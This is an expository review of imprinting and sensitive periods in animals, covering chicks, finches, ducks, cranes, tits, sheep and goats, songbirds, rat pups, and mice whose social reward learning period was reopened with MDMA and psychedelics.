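Bolhuis and Bateson gave chicks a box and then replaced it with a cylinder, a very different object. The chicks came to prefer the cylinder, but returned to the box once they had both. The box regained its advantage because the chick's memory of it had taken up more of the available connections in the brain before the cylinder arrived.

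In the model, a longer first attachment is also harder to reverse. If the box had taken nine places, the cylinder could have only one. Even at half strength, the box's links would total 4.5 against the cylinder's 1, for a score of 82. The new object would weaken the preference without reversing it, as happened with Hindman's chicks. This would also explain why a new object had less effect on chicks trained for an hour than on those trained for 15 minutes.

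The objects' shared shape can explain why the first preference returned less clearly when they differed only in colour. Suppose five of the ten links respond to the shared shape, three to the first object's colour and two to the second's. The chick then has eight links for the first object and seven for the second. Its score is 100 × 8 ÷ 15, or about 53, which would be hard to distinguish from no preference (50) in a small experiment.

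The model less clearly predicts the return of the first preference after isolation. In the example, the strengths are 3 for the box and 4 for the cylinder when isolation begins. If all the links weaken by the same proportion, the chick will still prefer the cylinder. The box regains its advantage only if its links have already weakened as far as they can, so that its strength stays at 3 while the cylinder's falls from 4 to 2. The model can therefore fit Cherfas and Scott's result only with this extra assumption about how links weaken.

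McCabe describes a later computer version of the model with a different rule. A link weakens when its input is inactive but the part of the executive system it leads to is active. If that part is inactive, the link does not change. The box's links therefore weaken while the chick responds to the cylinder, but not through the passage of time alone. This makes the return after isolation harder to explain, since a chick with nothing to follow should keep roughly the same balance between the two objects.

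Kent's finding about four hours of separation is also hard to explain with the simple model. A strange hen has no links at first, so the chick should prefer the familiar hen even if her links are weak. The model could explain the result if the two hens share nearly all their links and the chick tells them apart by only a few, which weaken quickly. In the model, a chick can imprint on a third object only if the earlier objects have left some places free.

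The model also doesn't explain why a fowl is harder to replace than a box, because its example works the same way whichever object has a head. To produce the difference, either the fowl must take up more places or an inborn attraction must add to the learned links. The later computer version includes a direct path from an object's features to behaviour, so a predisposition can affect approach without going through the memory of a particular object. This agrees with Bolhuis's explanation, but it means that competition between memories can't account for the difference by itself.

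## Does early rearing decide whom an animal will court?

Lorenz relied largely on one Muscovy drake, reared by geese, for his claim that a bird courts the kind of animal it first followed. Early experience does affect mate choice in many animals, including more than 100 bird species and some insects, spiders, fishes and mammals (*The coevolution of sexual imprinting by males and females*). But a bird could learn whom to follow and whom to court from different experiences at different ages.

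In 1962 Bambridge let day-old chicks imprint on one of two artificial objects and then injected them with testosterone every day from day five, so that they behaved sexually while still very young. On days 19 and 20, they directed this behaviour almost entirely at the familiar object. Bolhuis points out that the injections produced the behaviour artificially, so normal birds might choose differently as adults.

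In an experiment published in 1980, Vidal kept male domestic chicks with an artificial object for 15 days, starting on day 1, day 16 or day 31. The birds then lived alone until they were adults, at five months old, when Vidal gave them a choice between that object and a new one.

| Days with the object | Filial preference for it | Sexual preference for it at five months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 15 | Strong | Not significant |
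| 16 to 30 | Strong | Not significant |
| 31 to 45 | Not significant | Strong |

Cockerels in the first two groups behaved sexually towards the objects but favoured neither. The third group had seen its object a month more recently than the first group had, so forgetting might explain part of the difference, but not why the third group courted an object to which it had no clear filial attachment. Vidal concluded that a sexual preference is not a direct result of filial imprinting.

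The best age for learning also depends on the species and perhaps on the object. In 1977 Gallagher kept young male quail with an albino female for ten days. Males kept with her from day 6 to day 15 were much more likely to prefer an albino to a normal female later than males kept with her at younger or older ages. That is much earlier than the best age for Vidal's cockerels, but part of the difference may be that Gallagher used a live bird.

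Male quail don't seem to need hormones from the testes to learn a sexual preference for the strain they grew up with, though they do need testosterone to express it. Hutchison and Bateson castrated male quail and later gave some of them testosterone just before a choice test. Those males preferred the familiar strain, as intact males did, while castrated males without testosterone showed no sexual behaviour at all. However, the adrenal glands may have supplied a little testosterone during rearing.

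*Imprinting* (McCabe, 2013) dates sexual imprinting to around the onset of sexual maturity, later than any of these ages. Work on zebra finches suggests why researchers could reasonably disagree about the timing.

### The first courtship

The German ethologist Klaus Immelmann cross-fostered zebra finches by having Bengalese finches, a domesticated relative, rear them. When the young males matured, they courted Bengalese finch females. In Immelmann's earlier studies, living with a zebra finch female later did not change this preference, which seemed to last for life, as Lorenz would have predicted.

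In 1991 Kruijt and Meeuwissen showed that a male's early preference could change. Their zebra finch males lived with Bengalese finch foster parents for 40 days and then alone. Males given a choice test at 100 days old strongly preferred to sing to Bengalese females. Other males, without being tested first, spent three months with a zebra finch female they could breed with, and their preference shifted clearly towards zebra finches.

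A third set of males had several choice tests between 100 and 120 days of age, before spending the same three months with a zebra finch. These males tended to keep preferring Bengalese females. Immelmann and his colleagues found a similar result that year with only two 20-minute tests. More than half of their males kept the preference for Bengalese finches through several months with a female of their own species. According to *Influence of adult courtship experience on the development of sexual preferences* (1991), the birds made the same choices 7 to 12 months later.

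Males can court during a choice test, and in these tests all of them had courted mainly the Bengalese female. Both research groups therefore proposed that sexual imprinting has two stages. A young male first learns what his parents look like, and his first courtship as an adult then consolidates the resulting preference or allows a new one to replace it. This could also explain why the preference had once looked permanent, since testing a male before trying to change his preference may itself consolidate it.

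Because the males in these experiments had also spent far longer with the zebra finch than with the Bengalese finch, the results did not show that the first encounter was what mattered. Bischof and Clayton (1991), in *Stabilization of Sexual Preferences by Sexual Experience in Male Zebra Finches*, gave each male a week with a female of one species and, three days later, a week with a female of the other, varying which species came first. They then tested him three times with two unfamiliar females. The Bengalese females had grown up with zebra finch parents, so they responded to zebra finch males with courtship displays, as the zebra finch females did.

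| Foster or natural parents | First adult female | Average share of song directed at the zebra finch |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra finches | Zebra finch | 100% |
| Zebra finches | Bengalese finch | 96% |
| Bengalese finches | Zebra finch | 48% |
| Bengalese finches | Bengalese finch | 15% |

The order of exposure made a large difference to males reared by Bengalese finches, even though all of them spent the same time with each species. In the group that averaged 48 per cent, four of the ten males preferred zebra finches, four preferred Bengalese finches, and only two had no clear preference. So exposure to the first female did not simply replace what the males had learned in the nest.

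To find out why these males differed, Bischof and Clayton reared another group in the same way and watched them closely. Males that sang more to the zebra finch female in the first week later preferred zebra finches more strongly (a correlation of 0.65). Nothing they did in the second week, with the Bengalese finch, predicted their choice. This fits the idea that the first courtship consolidates a preference. However, males that already preferred zebra finches would also have sung more to one, so the preference may have caused the singing.

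The males seem to have learned about species rather than individuals. Their choices between the two females they had lived with closely matched their choices between two strangers (correlation 0.90).

All these birds had lived alone from day 40 to day 100, which never happens to a finch in a flock. Bischof and Clayton suspect that the isolation made one encounter unusually powerful, and that consolidation normally takes several meetings with females. *Sexual imprinting in female zebra finches* (1996) reports that females also consolidate their preferences, but more slowly. It raises the possibility that a female would do so faster if she had somewhere to breed.

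On this account, the age at which a bird appears to learn whom to court depends on which stage the experimenter studies. The preference a bird forms in the nest can change until it starts courting, and what it courts first helps determine whether the preference lasts.

### Do birds favour their own species?

In Bischof and Clayton's experiment, meeting the other species first hardly affected males with zebra finch parents but strongly affected males with Bengalese parents. Bischof and Clayton took this as evidence of a bias towards the bird's own species, which makes a preference for that species more stable. But the males with Bengalese parents had also grown up with zebra finch siblings, so they were familiar with both species, while the males with zebra finch parents had no early experience of Bengalese finches.

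In 1965, Schutz reared mallards with other species. Most males later tended to mate with a female of the foster species, but a minority still preferred mallards. The females preferred mallard males whatever species had reared them. Schutz concluded that mallards, especially females, respond innately to the features of their own kind.

Kruijt pointed out that the females' choice of mates might not show their own preferences. Schutz had released them onto a large pond, where mallard males that had grown up among mallards probably courted them vigorously. A female might have accepted a male because he pursued her, in which case the pairing would reflect his upbringing.

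Bossema and Kruijt tested this with two strains of mallard, one white and one with the wild colouring. They reared all the females and some of the males with their own strain, and the other males with the other strain. The females mated with whichever males courted them, whatever their colour. A later experiment produced the same result with wire between the sexes, so the first result was not just due to males forcing themselves on females. When the experimenters arranged for the males to be equally active, females tended to choose the strain they had grown up with.

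This shows that Schutz's females could have chosen as they did without any inborn preference. But they may still have had one. Both strains were mallards, so a female with an inborn preference for mallard features might find them in a white drake as easily as in a wild-coloured one.

Another reason to doubt that female ducks learn from their parents what a mate should look like is that, in most ducks that breed in temperate regions, males are absent while the ducklings grow up. *Interspecific forced copulations generate most hybrids in broadly sympatric ducks* points out that a female duckling in another species' brood therefore has no chance to imprint on that species' adult males. She could still learn from her foster mother or siblings, but drakes of many species look very different from the females.

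Male zebra finches provide a better test, because an experimenter can have a chick raised by one parent of its own species and one of another. Immelmann found that males raised by such mixed pairs preferred to court zebra finches. Because the males had been with both species since hatching, their preference looked like an inborn bias.

Carel ten Cate repeated the experiment in 1982 and found the same preference. He also watched the families for the chicks' first 55 days and found that the zebra finch parent spent significantly more time in social contact with the young than the Bengalese parent did. In a second experiment, he reduced that contact by putting the zebra finch parent behind wire mesh or replacing it with a stuffed one, and the males' preferences shifted towards Bengalese finches. Their apparent bias towards their own species had depended at least partly on which parent gave them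 more attention.

Unpleasant contact can shape a male's preference too. Ten Cate and his colleagues also housed young males reared by zebra finches with Bengalese finches from day 30 to day 60. The more the two species interacted, the more likely the males were to prefer a Bengalese female. Sitting pressed together and aggression by the Bengalese finches towards the young males had the most effect. If the preference depended only on reward, pecking and chasing should have weakened it.

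Within families, too, the amount of contact seems to matter. Bischof and Clayton had four clutches with more than one male. In each, the brother that begged more and got more food from the Bengalese foster parents later had a stronger preference for Bengalese females. Four clutches are very few, but comparing brothers rules out some differences between families as explanations.

Siblings can also influence a male's preference. In a 1983 experiment, zebra finch males raised by Bengalese finches with at most one zebra finch sibling courted only Bengalese females. Many males with two to four such siblings directed at least 5 per cent of their song at a zebra finch female, and some preferred her. Bischof and Clayton found no effect of contact with siblings, perhaps because they separated the birds at 40 days, before the age when young finches spend much of their time together.

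Bolhuis concludes that differences in social contact can explain all these results without an inborn bias towards the bird's own species. That is correct, but none of the experiments rules out a weak bias. An inborn tendency could also act indirectly, if zebra finch parents respond more to zebra finch chicks, or if those chicks beg more effectively from them. The chick would then learn to prefer its own species because inborn behaviour had increased its contact with them.

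Finches may learn preferences for song as well as looks. Captive populations of zebra finches can differ in both size and song, and birds tend to pair within their own population. To separate the two influences, researchers swapped eggs between four populations, so that some chicks inherited the body of one population and learned the song of another. The results, reported in *Machine learning reveals cryptic dialects that explain mate choice in a songbird*, suggest that the birds chose mates by learned song rather than body type.

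### A preference for slight difference

Patrick Bateson found that young adult male Japanese quail preferred females that looked slightly different from their nestmates. This preference steers them away from their sisters, which they would favor if they simply courted whatever most resembled their early companions. Chicks learning about a mother also go through a phase of preferring slight novelty.

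In 1982 Bateson gave quail that had grown up in groups a choice between birds of the opposite sex that were related to them to different degrees. Both males and females preferred first cousins to siblings, more distant relatives and strangers. They preferred a cousin even to a sibling they had never met, so they weren't just avoiding familiar birds. They had evidently learned something about how their family looked and applied it to new birds. Relatives tend to look alike, and a cousin usually looks a little different from a sibling, so a quail can do this without knowing which birds are its cousins.

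Bateson called the benefit of this preference optimal outbreeding. Close relatives are likely to carry the same harmful genes, and their young may inherit two copies. For any given gene, the chance that a chick inherits two copies from the same ancestor is 1 in 4 if its parents are full siblings and 1 in 16 if they are first cousins. But mating with a very different bird may also be harmful, for instance by breaking up combinations of genes that work well together. The best mate would then be a moderately distant relative.

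To take invented numbers, suppose inbreeding reduces a pair's breeding success by 8 units if they are siblings, 2 if they are first cousins and 0 if they are unrelated, while outbreeding reduces it by 0, 1 and 4 units respectively. The total reductions are 8, 3 and 4, so cousins do best. If outbreeding does only half as much harm, the totals are 8, 2.5 and 2, and unrelated pairs do best. Bateson's explanation therefore works only if outbreeding also reduces breeding success substantially.

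Bateson found that quail reared with their siblings laid fertile eggs sooner when paired with first cousins than with siblings or distant relations. This is what optimal outbreeding predicts. But birds that find each other attractive may mate sooner, so the earlier eggs could be a result of the preference rather than evidence of why it evolved.

Domestic hens, like the quail, prefer males that are neither completely familiar nor completely strange. Bolhuis and his colleagues reared female chicks in small groups with one male, and removed him when the chicks were about three months old. Five days later, each female could approach him, an unfamiliar male of his strain, or an unfamiliar male of a different strain. The females spent the most time with the unfamiliar male of the familiar strain. Unlike the quail experiment, this one varied strain rather than degree of kinship.

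This preference also links sexual imprinting to filial imprinting. McCabe reports that chickens did not develop it if their IMM, the brain region that stores filial imprinting memories, was surgically destroyed shortly after hatching. One explanation is that chickens draw on their earliest memories when they choose a mate. But the damage was permanent, so it may equally have prevented the birds from learning what other chickens looked like at any later age. Kruijt's view that the two processes have partly overlapping causes still seems the safest.

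### Cranes and tits in the wild

A caged bird may court the wrong species because it has no suitable mate available, or because the experimenter isolated it at an important age. American and Canadian wildlife agencies unintentionally ran a much larger experiment with free-living birds when they tried to start a second migratory population of the endangered whooping crane. From 1975 to 1988, they put 289 whooping crane eggs into the nests of wild sandhill cranes, a more common species, in and around the Grays Lake refuge in Idaho.

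The sandhill foster parents successfully hatched the whooping crane eggs, reared the chicks and led them on migration to New Mexico. But Lewis (1999), in *Population recovery techniques in North America using captive-reared cranes*, reports that none of the whooping cranes paired. The agencies gave up, partly for this reason and partly because so many of the birds died. Lewis says the survivors appeared to have imprinted on sandhill cranes, both socially and sexually.

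Whooping cranes can court the species that has cared for them. A captive female called Tex formed a pair bond with the biologist George Archibald, who moved in with her for several months in 1976 and danced with her as a male crane would. She laid her first egg the next spring, at age ten, according to Journey North. After artificial insemination failed several times, she laid a fertile egg in 1981, which keepers took away to hatch.

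The Grays Lake birds had other problems, however. The flock peaked at 37 birds in 1985. Males outnumbered females, which survived less well with sandhill parents. Lewis told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the females scattered in summer, leaving the males alone at Grays Lake. He suspected that the females had imprinted wrongly and thought the males were not to blame. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that some males claimed territories and built nests. In a flock this small and scattered, some birds would have had trouble finding a mate whatever they had imprinted on.

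The whooping cranes later released in Florida provide a rough comparison. They had been raised by whooping crane parents or by keepers in crane costumes, who did not talk near the chicks and kept live cranes in the next pen as models. By May 1998, about 60 of the 151 released cranes were alive, and five young pairs had built nests, although none had yet laid eggs. These cranes did not migrate, so the females could not scatter in the same way. The comparison makes it more likely that the sandhill parents were part of the problem at Grays Lake, but it can't show how large a part.

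Tore Slagsvold and his colleagues in Norway ran a properly controlled experiment. They moved eggs between the nests of wild blue tits and great tits, which live in the same woods, and followed the young birds after they left the nest. *Sexual imprinting and the origin of obligate brood parasitism in birds* reports that great tits survived well in blue tit nests but later gave blue tit alarm calls and kept company with blue tits. Resident females attacked caged intruders of the wrong species. The fostered great tits bred much less successfully than control birds, and some of both sexes neither attracted nor accepted a mate of their own species.

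The effect was strongest when the great tits had shared the nest with blue tit chicks rather than with other great tits. So both siblings and parents influenced the outcome, as with the zebra finches.

In that study, fewer of the fostered great tits than of the controls returned to breed locally. They may have bred poorly because blue tits raise weak great tits. But Slagsvold, Hansen and colleagues (2002), in *Mate choice and imprinting in birds studied by cross-fostering in the wild*, saw similar proportions of both groups the next year, 12 per cent of 155 great tits from blue tit nests and 13 per cent of 196 controls. If the fostered birds survive as well as the others, they more likely fail to breed because of what they have learned.

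The fostered tits learned feeding habits as well as whom to court. Slagsvold and Wiebe (2006), in *Learning the ecological niche*, found that fostered blue tits and great tits fed more like their foster species for life.

Blue tits and great tits also reared pied flycatchers, but the flycatchers did not imprint on their foster parents. The males did learn from them, adding pieces of tit song to their own. Research on related flycatchers suggests that genes on a sex chromosome control which males a female prefers. Researchers had looked for such an inborn bias in mallards and zebra finches, with less success. Flycatchers and tits nest in the same woods and feed their helpless young in much the same way, so the difference in imprinting must come from the birds themselves.

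### Sheep raised by goats

In 1992 the neuroscientist Keith Kendrick in Cambridge and the zoologist John Skinner in Pretoria set out to test whether mammals also learn from their mothers whom to court. They chose sheep and goats because mothers of both species bond strongly with individual young. Goats fostered 21 newborn lambs and sheep fostered 18 newborn kids, according to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys* (1998).

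The experiment separated the effect of a mother from the effect of company. All the animals lived in mixed groups of sheep and goats, so a lamb with a goat mother saw other sheep every day. Some fostered animals also grew up with a sibling of their own species, and others with one of the foster species. For comparison, the researchers kept animals with their natural mothers in the same groups.

Goats play and groom themselves more than sheep do. Lambs fostered by goats played and groomed themselves more than usual, and kids fostered by sheep did so less. But both still called, climbed, browsed and fought like their own species.

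Once mature, sheep and goats fostered by the other species repeatedly chose between tethered sheep and goats of both sexes. Kendrick (2002) reports in *Is having a good parent more important than having good genes?* that males almost always chose to socialize and mate with their foster mother's species, though they sometimes mated with their own, especially if they had no alternative. Females shifted less towards the foster species and, in Kendrick's account, chose the two about equally. Having a sibling of either species made no difference. Animals raised by their natural mothers chose only their own species, although they too had lived with both from birth.

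Photographs of faces produced the same preferences, so the animals had learned at least partly what a mate's face should look like.

The researchers then moved the fostered animals into flocks of their own species and tested them every year. *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001) reports that the males' preferences had hardly changed after three years. Within one or two years, the females were mating only with their own species, although they kept some social interest in females of the foster species. Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues (1998) wrote in their first report, *Mothers determine sexual preferences*, that the bond with the mother may irreversibly determine a male's preferences.

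That is true only in the sense that applies to Lorenz's bittern. The male sheep and goats would mate with their own species but still preferred the other species when they had a choice. Three years is a long test, though these animals can live for a decade or more.

Rearing does not easily explain the difference between the sexes, since the researchers found no sign that mothers treated sons and daughters differently. Testosterone in adult life doesn't explain it either. Males castrated within two days of birth had only slightly weaker social preferences than intact males, and a short course of testosterone gave them the same mating preferences as intact males. Kendrick thinks testosterone acting on the male brain before or just after birth makes sons more susceptible to their mother's influence. This is a plausible guess, but the experiment did not vary hormones before birth.

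An older experiment, *Species affinities in domestic sheep and goats* (Price and Tomlinson, 1979), found male sheep and goats much more flexible. The researchers took 27 male lambs and 27 male kids from their mothers before they had suckled, and bottle-fed them. They housed 15 lambs with 15 kids in mixed pairs, out of sight of all other animals, and paired the rest with their own species.

At about eight months, each animal spent a day in a pasture with six male goats in one enclosure and six rams in another. Lambs from mixed pairs spent more time beside the goats than other lambs did, and kids from mixed pairs spent more time beside the sheep than other kids did. But after 34 to 90 days in a flock of their own species, the animals from mixed pairs no longer differed from the others. Price and Tomlinson concluded that 60 to 90 days were enough to reverse a preference that had lasted since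 birth.

Kendrick's males kept their preference for three years, whereas Price and Tomlinson's animals lost theirs in about three months. The most obvious difference is that Kendrick's males had a mother of the other species, while Price and Tomlinson's animals had only a companion of the same age. This agrees with Kendrick's finding that siblings made no difference, and with ten Cate's finding that the more attentive parent has more influence. But Price and Tomlinson measured only which herd of males an animal stood beside, not which females it would court. Their goats also called, paced and reared up when a newcomer arrived, while the sheep mostly ignored it. Three of the 11 control sheep preferred the goats without ever having lived with one, so the test partly measured how interesting the herds were.

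A sex difference also appears in some mouse species but not others. Delaney and Hoekstra had cotton mice and white-footed mice rear each other's young. Harvard Magazine's *Sexual imprinting and speciation in deer mice* reports that cotton mice of both sexes would later mate with the foster species. Among white-footed mice, only the males learned their preference from the parents that reared them. The females preferred their own species regardless of which species had raised them.

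## Do other animals acquire likes within set periods, and can these be reopened?

Songbirds, infant rats and young mice all learn certain things more readily at some ages than at others. A male bird performs his song rather than seeking it out, so it isn't a value in the way that a chick's companion is. But biologists who study song, like those who study imprinting, have had to ask how narrow the learning period is and how much the bird knows in advance.

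### Song templates and live tutors

The zoologist Peter Marler worked mainly with white-crowned sparrows, whose males normally learn their song from other males. A male that grows up without hearing adult song still produces some of the species' features, such as steady whistles, but his song lacks the detail of a wild male's. In experiments Marler published in 1970, young males copied recordings they heard between about 10 and 50 days of age. Recordings that began later had no effect. Males that heard both their own species and another copied their own. Those that heard only the other species sang much like males that had heard nothing.

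Marler concluded that a sparrow hatches with a rough template of its species' song. At first the template filters what the young male memorizes. The memory then makes the template more exact, and the male later practises until his song matches it. Masakazu Konishi had found in 1965 that sparrows he deafened before they began to sing produced even less normal songs than isolated males did. Even a male that has never heard another bird sing evidently has to hear himself to use the template.

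Songbirds can memorize a song many months before they sing its final form. According to *Acoustic adaptation to city noise through vocal learning by a songbird*, Nuttall's white-crowned sparrows acquire their song at a median age of 52 days and settle on its final form at a median of 323 days. Lorenz had described a similar delay in imprinting.

Later work on other species supports the idea of an inborn filter. *Rapid encoding of an internal model for imitative learning* describes song sparrows that grew up without hearing adult males and then, at 50 days old, heard recordings of their own and other species. They copied a few of their own species' songs very faithfully, regardless of how often they had heard each one. Zebra finches can memorize a song from only about two hours of exposure.

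In 1984 Luis Baptista and Lewis Petrinovich reported that a living tutor could overcome both of Marler's limits. They housed hand-reared white-crowned sparrows, already 50 days old, next to an adult the young birds could see and interact with. Many learned the adult's song. Some copied the song of a strawberry finch, an Asian species, although they could hear white-crowned sparrows singing nearby.

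A live bird moves, responds and may go on singing for weeks, among other differences from a recording, so we can't tell from this which difference mattered. Marler's age limit may also have been too early. *Acoustic adaptation to city noise* gives a range of 20 to 130 days for song learning in Nuttall's sparrows. If some of the late learning in that range came from recordings, live tutors extended the period by less than they first seemed to. But a later age limit would not easily explain why sparrows learned strawberry finch song. The sparrow's template, like the chick's preference for heads, influences what the bird learns without preventing it from learning something else.

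Noise, as well as the company of a tutor, can influence which songs a sparrow copies. In the city noise experiment, 11 young males heard low-pitched and high-pitched versions of their own species' songs through city-like noise, and 6 others heard the songs and the noise at separate times. The males that heard them together learned the songs that the noise masked less, and sang them at a higher pitch. All of these songs fit the template, so which ones the males learned depended on what they could hear.

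"Template" has since acquired a second meaning. *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong* (Yazaki-Sugiyama, 2024) uses it for the young bird's memory of its tutor's song, whereas Marler's template exists before the bird hears a tutor. A zebra finch that has missed its chance to hear a tutor therefore lacks a template in the newer sense but may still have one in Marler's.

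A young bird's own activity can help start the period for learning song. Leitão and Gahr (2024), in *Babbling opens the sensory phase for imitative vocal learning*, report that young birds begin to memorize a tutor's song when they start to babble. Researchers had thought that birds memorized a song first, then began to imitate it by babbling. The end of the period can depend on experience too. In the 1980s Lucy Eales found that zebra finches with no adult male to copy could still learn a song after the usual age, as we would expect if learning one song helps end the period. *Evidence for Teaching in an Australian Songbird* describes songbirds that keep adding to their songs as adults, or become able to learn again each season.

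### A smell that comes with a shock

Some mammals learn smells in a way that closely resembles filial imprinting. McCabe describes newborn spiny mice that came to prefer cinnamon or cumin after smelling it during a sensitive period, and kept the preference for up to ten days. In rats, the neuroscientist Regina Sullivan and her colleagues found that a pup's age determines whether a painful experience makes it like or dislike a smell.

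Rat pups are blind and deaf at birth and have to learn their mother's smell. Sullivan's group gave pups an unfamiliar odour together with a shock of 0.5 milliamps. In later tests, pups up to about nine days old approached the odour, while older pups avoided it and froze when they smelled it. *Developmental Neurobiology of the Rat Attachment System and Its Modulation by Stress* adds that young pups also learn a new maternal odour when it is paired with pleasant stimuli. For about the first nine days, it seems to matter little whether a smell is paired with something pleasant or painful.

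Young pups do seem to feel the shock. *Unique neurobiology during the sensitive period for attachment* reports that pain signals reach their amygdala, a part of the brain that older animals need for learning fear. But the connections there don't change as they normally would during fear learning.

The shock does affect another part of the brain, the locus coeruleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem that makes the chemical messenger noradrenaline. *Animal Models for Functional Gastrointestinal Disorders* explains that stimulation releases noradrenaline into the olfactory bulb, which processes smells, and that this helps the pup learn to prefer the odour. After about nine days, less noradrenaline is available because receptors that restrain its release start to work and others that promote it become scarcer.

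By then the amygdala has begun to take part. When researchers temporarily silenced it with muscimol during training, older pups did not learn to avoid the odour. A younger pup's amygdala is mature enough to support fear learning but lacks corticosterone, a stress hormone. In the first days of life a pup has little of it, and a shock releases little more.

The mother's presence can temporarily reverse the change. *Early Life Trauma and Attachment* dates the sensitive period to days 1 to 9, followed by a transitional period from day 10 to about day 15. The review *Preverbal trauma as a history-dependent response architecture* (2026) describes an experiment in which pups of this transitional age received the same odour and shock, some alone and others with their mother. Those alone learned to avoid the odour, and their amygdala was active, while those with their mother learned to prefer it,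 without comparable amygdala activity.

The mother's presence had lowered the pups' corticosterone. When the experimenters restored the hormone, the pups learned to avoid the odour even beside their mother. They got this result when they put corticosterone directly into the amygdala, so the hormone is less likely to have worked by making the pups generally upset.

Two pups of the same age can therefore form opposite preferences after the same painful experience. Age matters largely because it changes how much corticosterone reaches the amygdala, and company also changes that amount. Corticosterone affects the direction of a rat pup's preference, whereas thyroid hormone affects whether a chick forms a preference at all.

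These results also bear on Lorenz's claim that imprinting needs no reward. Ordinary pleasure can't explain why a pup approaches a smell it has met only with shocks. Similarly, Ten Cate's young finches were more likely to court Bengalese finches if Bengalese finches had been aggressive towards them, although these finches were well past infancy and may have learned in a different way from the pups.

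### Learning to like a place with company

Older animals can also learn to like a neutral thing because of what comes with it. Gül Dölen's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University tested this in mice, using companions as the reward and cage bedding as the neutral thing. A mouse first spends half an hour in a box with a different type of bedding on each side. It then lives for 24 hours with its cage mates on one type and for 24 hours alone on the other, before returning to the box for another half-hour. If it now spends longer on the bedding it shared with its companions, it has presumably found their company rewarding and linked the bedding with it. The bedding in the box is fresh, so the smell of the other mice plays no part.

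Dölen's group scores each mouse by dividing the time it spends on the social bedding after training by the time it spent there before. For example, a mouse that spends 900 seconds of an 1,800-second session there before training and 1,080 seconds afterwards has a score of 1,080 ÷ 900, or 1.2. A score of 1 means no change.

Nardou, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *Oxytocin-dependent reopening of a social reward learning critical period with MDMA*, tested male mice at 14 ages between 21 and 112 days. Judging from the statistics, they used 325 animals. The effect of company was greatest at 42 days, when mice become sexually mature, and then declined until 98 days, when the researchers considered the period closed. The pattern was much the same in females.

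Older mice could still learn about places in general. Mice of 42 and 98 days learned equally well to prefer a place where they had received cocaine. Adults were also about as active in the box as adolescents, so lower activity does not explain the age difference.

On average, adolescent mice learned from company and adults did not, but an individual mouse's age is a poor guide to its score. The same laboratory later fitted a curve of score against age to these data, and it explained only about 11 per cent of the variation.

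### A closed period or slower learning?

Other laboratories using the same short training have also found the preference in younger mice but not in older ones. In *Leptin enhances social motivation and reverses chronic unpredictable stress-induced social anhedonia*, unstressed mice of both sexes preferred the social bedding at six and a half weeks. Harda, Chrószcz and colleagues (2022), in *Establishment of a social conditioned place preference paradigm*, found the preference in 20 females at 8 weeks (p = 0.004) but not in 24 females at 14 weeks (p = 0.43).

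Harda and colleagues then gave 14-week-old females six days of training, alternating between company and isolation, instead of two. These mice did learn to prefer the social bedding (p = 0.001 for 32 animals). *Prosocial behavior, social reward and affective state discrimination* reports that the same laboratory later obtained this result in 16 adult females and 12 adult males.

Nardou's group calls adolescence a critical period. But the adults in Harda's study could still learn from company if they had more of it, so adolescence is only a sensitive period, unless the longer training works through a different kind of learning.

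The adult females in Harda's experiment learned only if they had lived with their sisters since birth. Females from different litters that had shared a cage since weaning, for about eight weeks, showed no effect even after six days of training. The mice may need to be related, or they may need to meet before they are about four weeks old. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but the second would mean that an earlier period determines whose company a mouse later finds rewarding.

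With longer training, adolescents may not have an advantage. Misiołek, Chrószcz and colleagues (2025), in *Adolescent mice exhibit lower reward sensitivity than adults*, gave mice of four ages the six-day version with siblings. Time on the social bedding increased by more than the average for the whole experiment in 71 per cent of adults, but in only 39 per cent of mice about 38 days old and 46 per cent of those about 43 days old, close to the age at which Nardou's mice had learned best. Among the youngest, at about 33 days, the figure was 63 per cent.

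This evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. When Misiołek and colleagues compared the average size of the increase instead, no two age groups differed significantly. Their mice also had initial preferences between the beddings, which varied with age and sex, and only mice that had company on the bedding they initially liked less showed any effect of training. In the study by Harda's team, mice came to prefer beech bedding over time even when they had company on both kinds. Both teams tried to control for these preferences by using equal or nearly equal numbers of mice for each bedding, but the preferences still make small differences between ages hard to trust.

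Misiołek and colleagues think adolescents find company and tasty food less rewarding than adults do when nothing else excites them. They don't attribute this to poorer learning, because adolescents need less training. A test after two days may therefore mostly measure how fast a mouse learns, while a test after six days may mostly measure how much it values the reward. If so, the two laboratories' results are compatible, and the adolescent peak reflects faster learning.

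### Reopening the period with drugs

Nardou's group gave 96-day-old adult mice a single injection of MDMA (ecstasy) and tested them two days later with the short training. The 11 treated mice learned to prefer the social bedding (p = 0.001), while 13 mice that received salt water did not (p = 0.54). The effect began within six hours, lasted at least two weeks and had gone by four weeks. Cocaine did not have this effect, and neither did MDMA if the mouse was alone when injected.

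In *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period* (Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues, 2023), the laboratory tested four other drugs. All of them reopened the period in adult males, but for different lengths of time.

| Drug | How long people feel its effects | Longest delay after which mice still learned | Shortest delay after which they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketamine | 30 to 120 minutes | 2 days | 1 week |
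| Psilocybin | 3 to 6 hours | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
| MDMA | 3 to 6 hours | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| LSD | 8 to 10 hours | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Ibogaine | 36 to 72 hours | 4 weeks | Not found by 4 weeks |

Nardou and colleagues describe the length of the reopened period as proportional to the length of the drug's effects in people. The drugs do fall in the same order on both measures, but with five drugs, two of them tied, this is only suggestive. If the relationship were strictly proportional, mice should go on learning for nearly 11 weeks after ibogaine, because its effects last at least 3.6 times as long as LSD's. The experiments show only that they do so for four weeks. A dose of LSD 50 times as large did not keep the period open any longer.

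All these tests used one day of company and one day of isolation. Since untreated adults can learn with more training, the drugs may have sped up learning rather than restored a lost ability. Researchers could test this by training treated and untreated adult mice for six days. If the treated mice did no better, the drugs would seem to affect mainly the speed of learning.

MDMA seems to work through oxytocin, a hormone that also carries signals in the brain. In young mice, oxytocin lastingly reduces the signals that reach certain cells in the nucleus accumbens, an area involved in reward. Nardou's group found that this reduction was much smaller in brain slices from 90-day-old mice than in slices from 40-day-old mice, but that giving the older mice MDMA two days earlier restored it. Each group in these measurements included only 5 to 11 cells.

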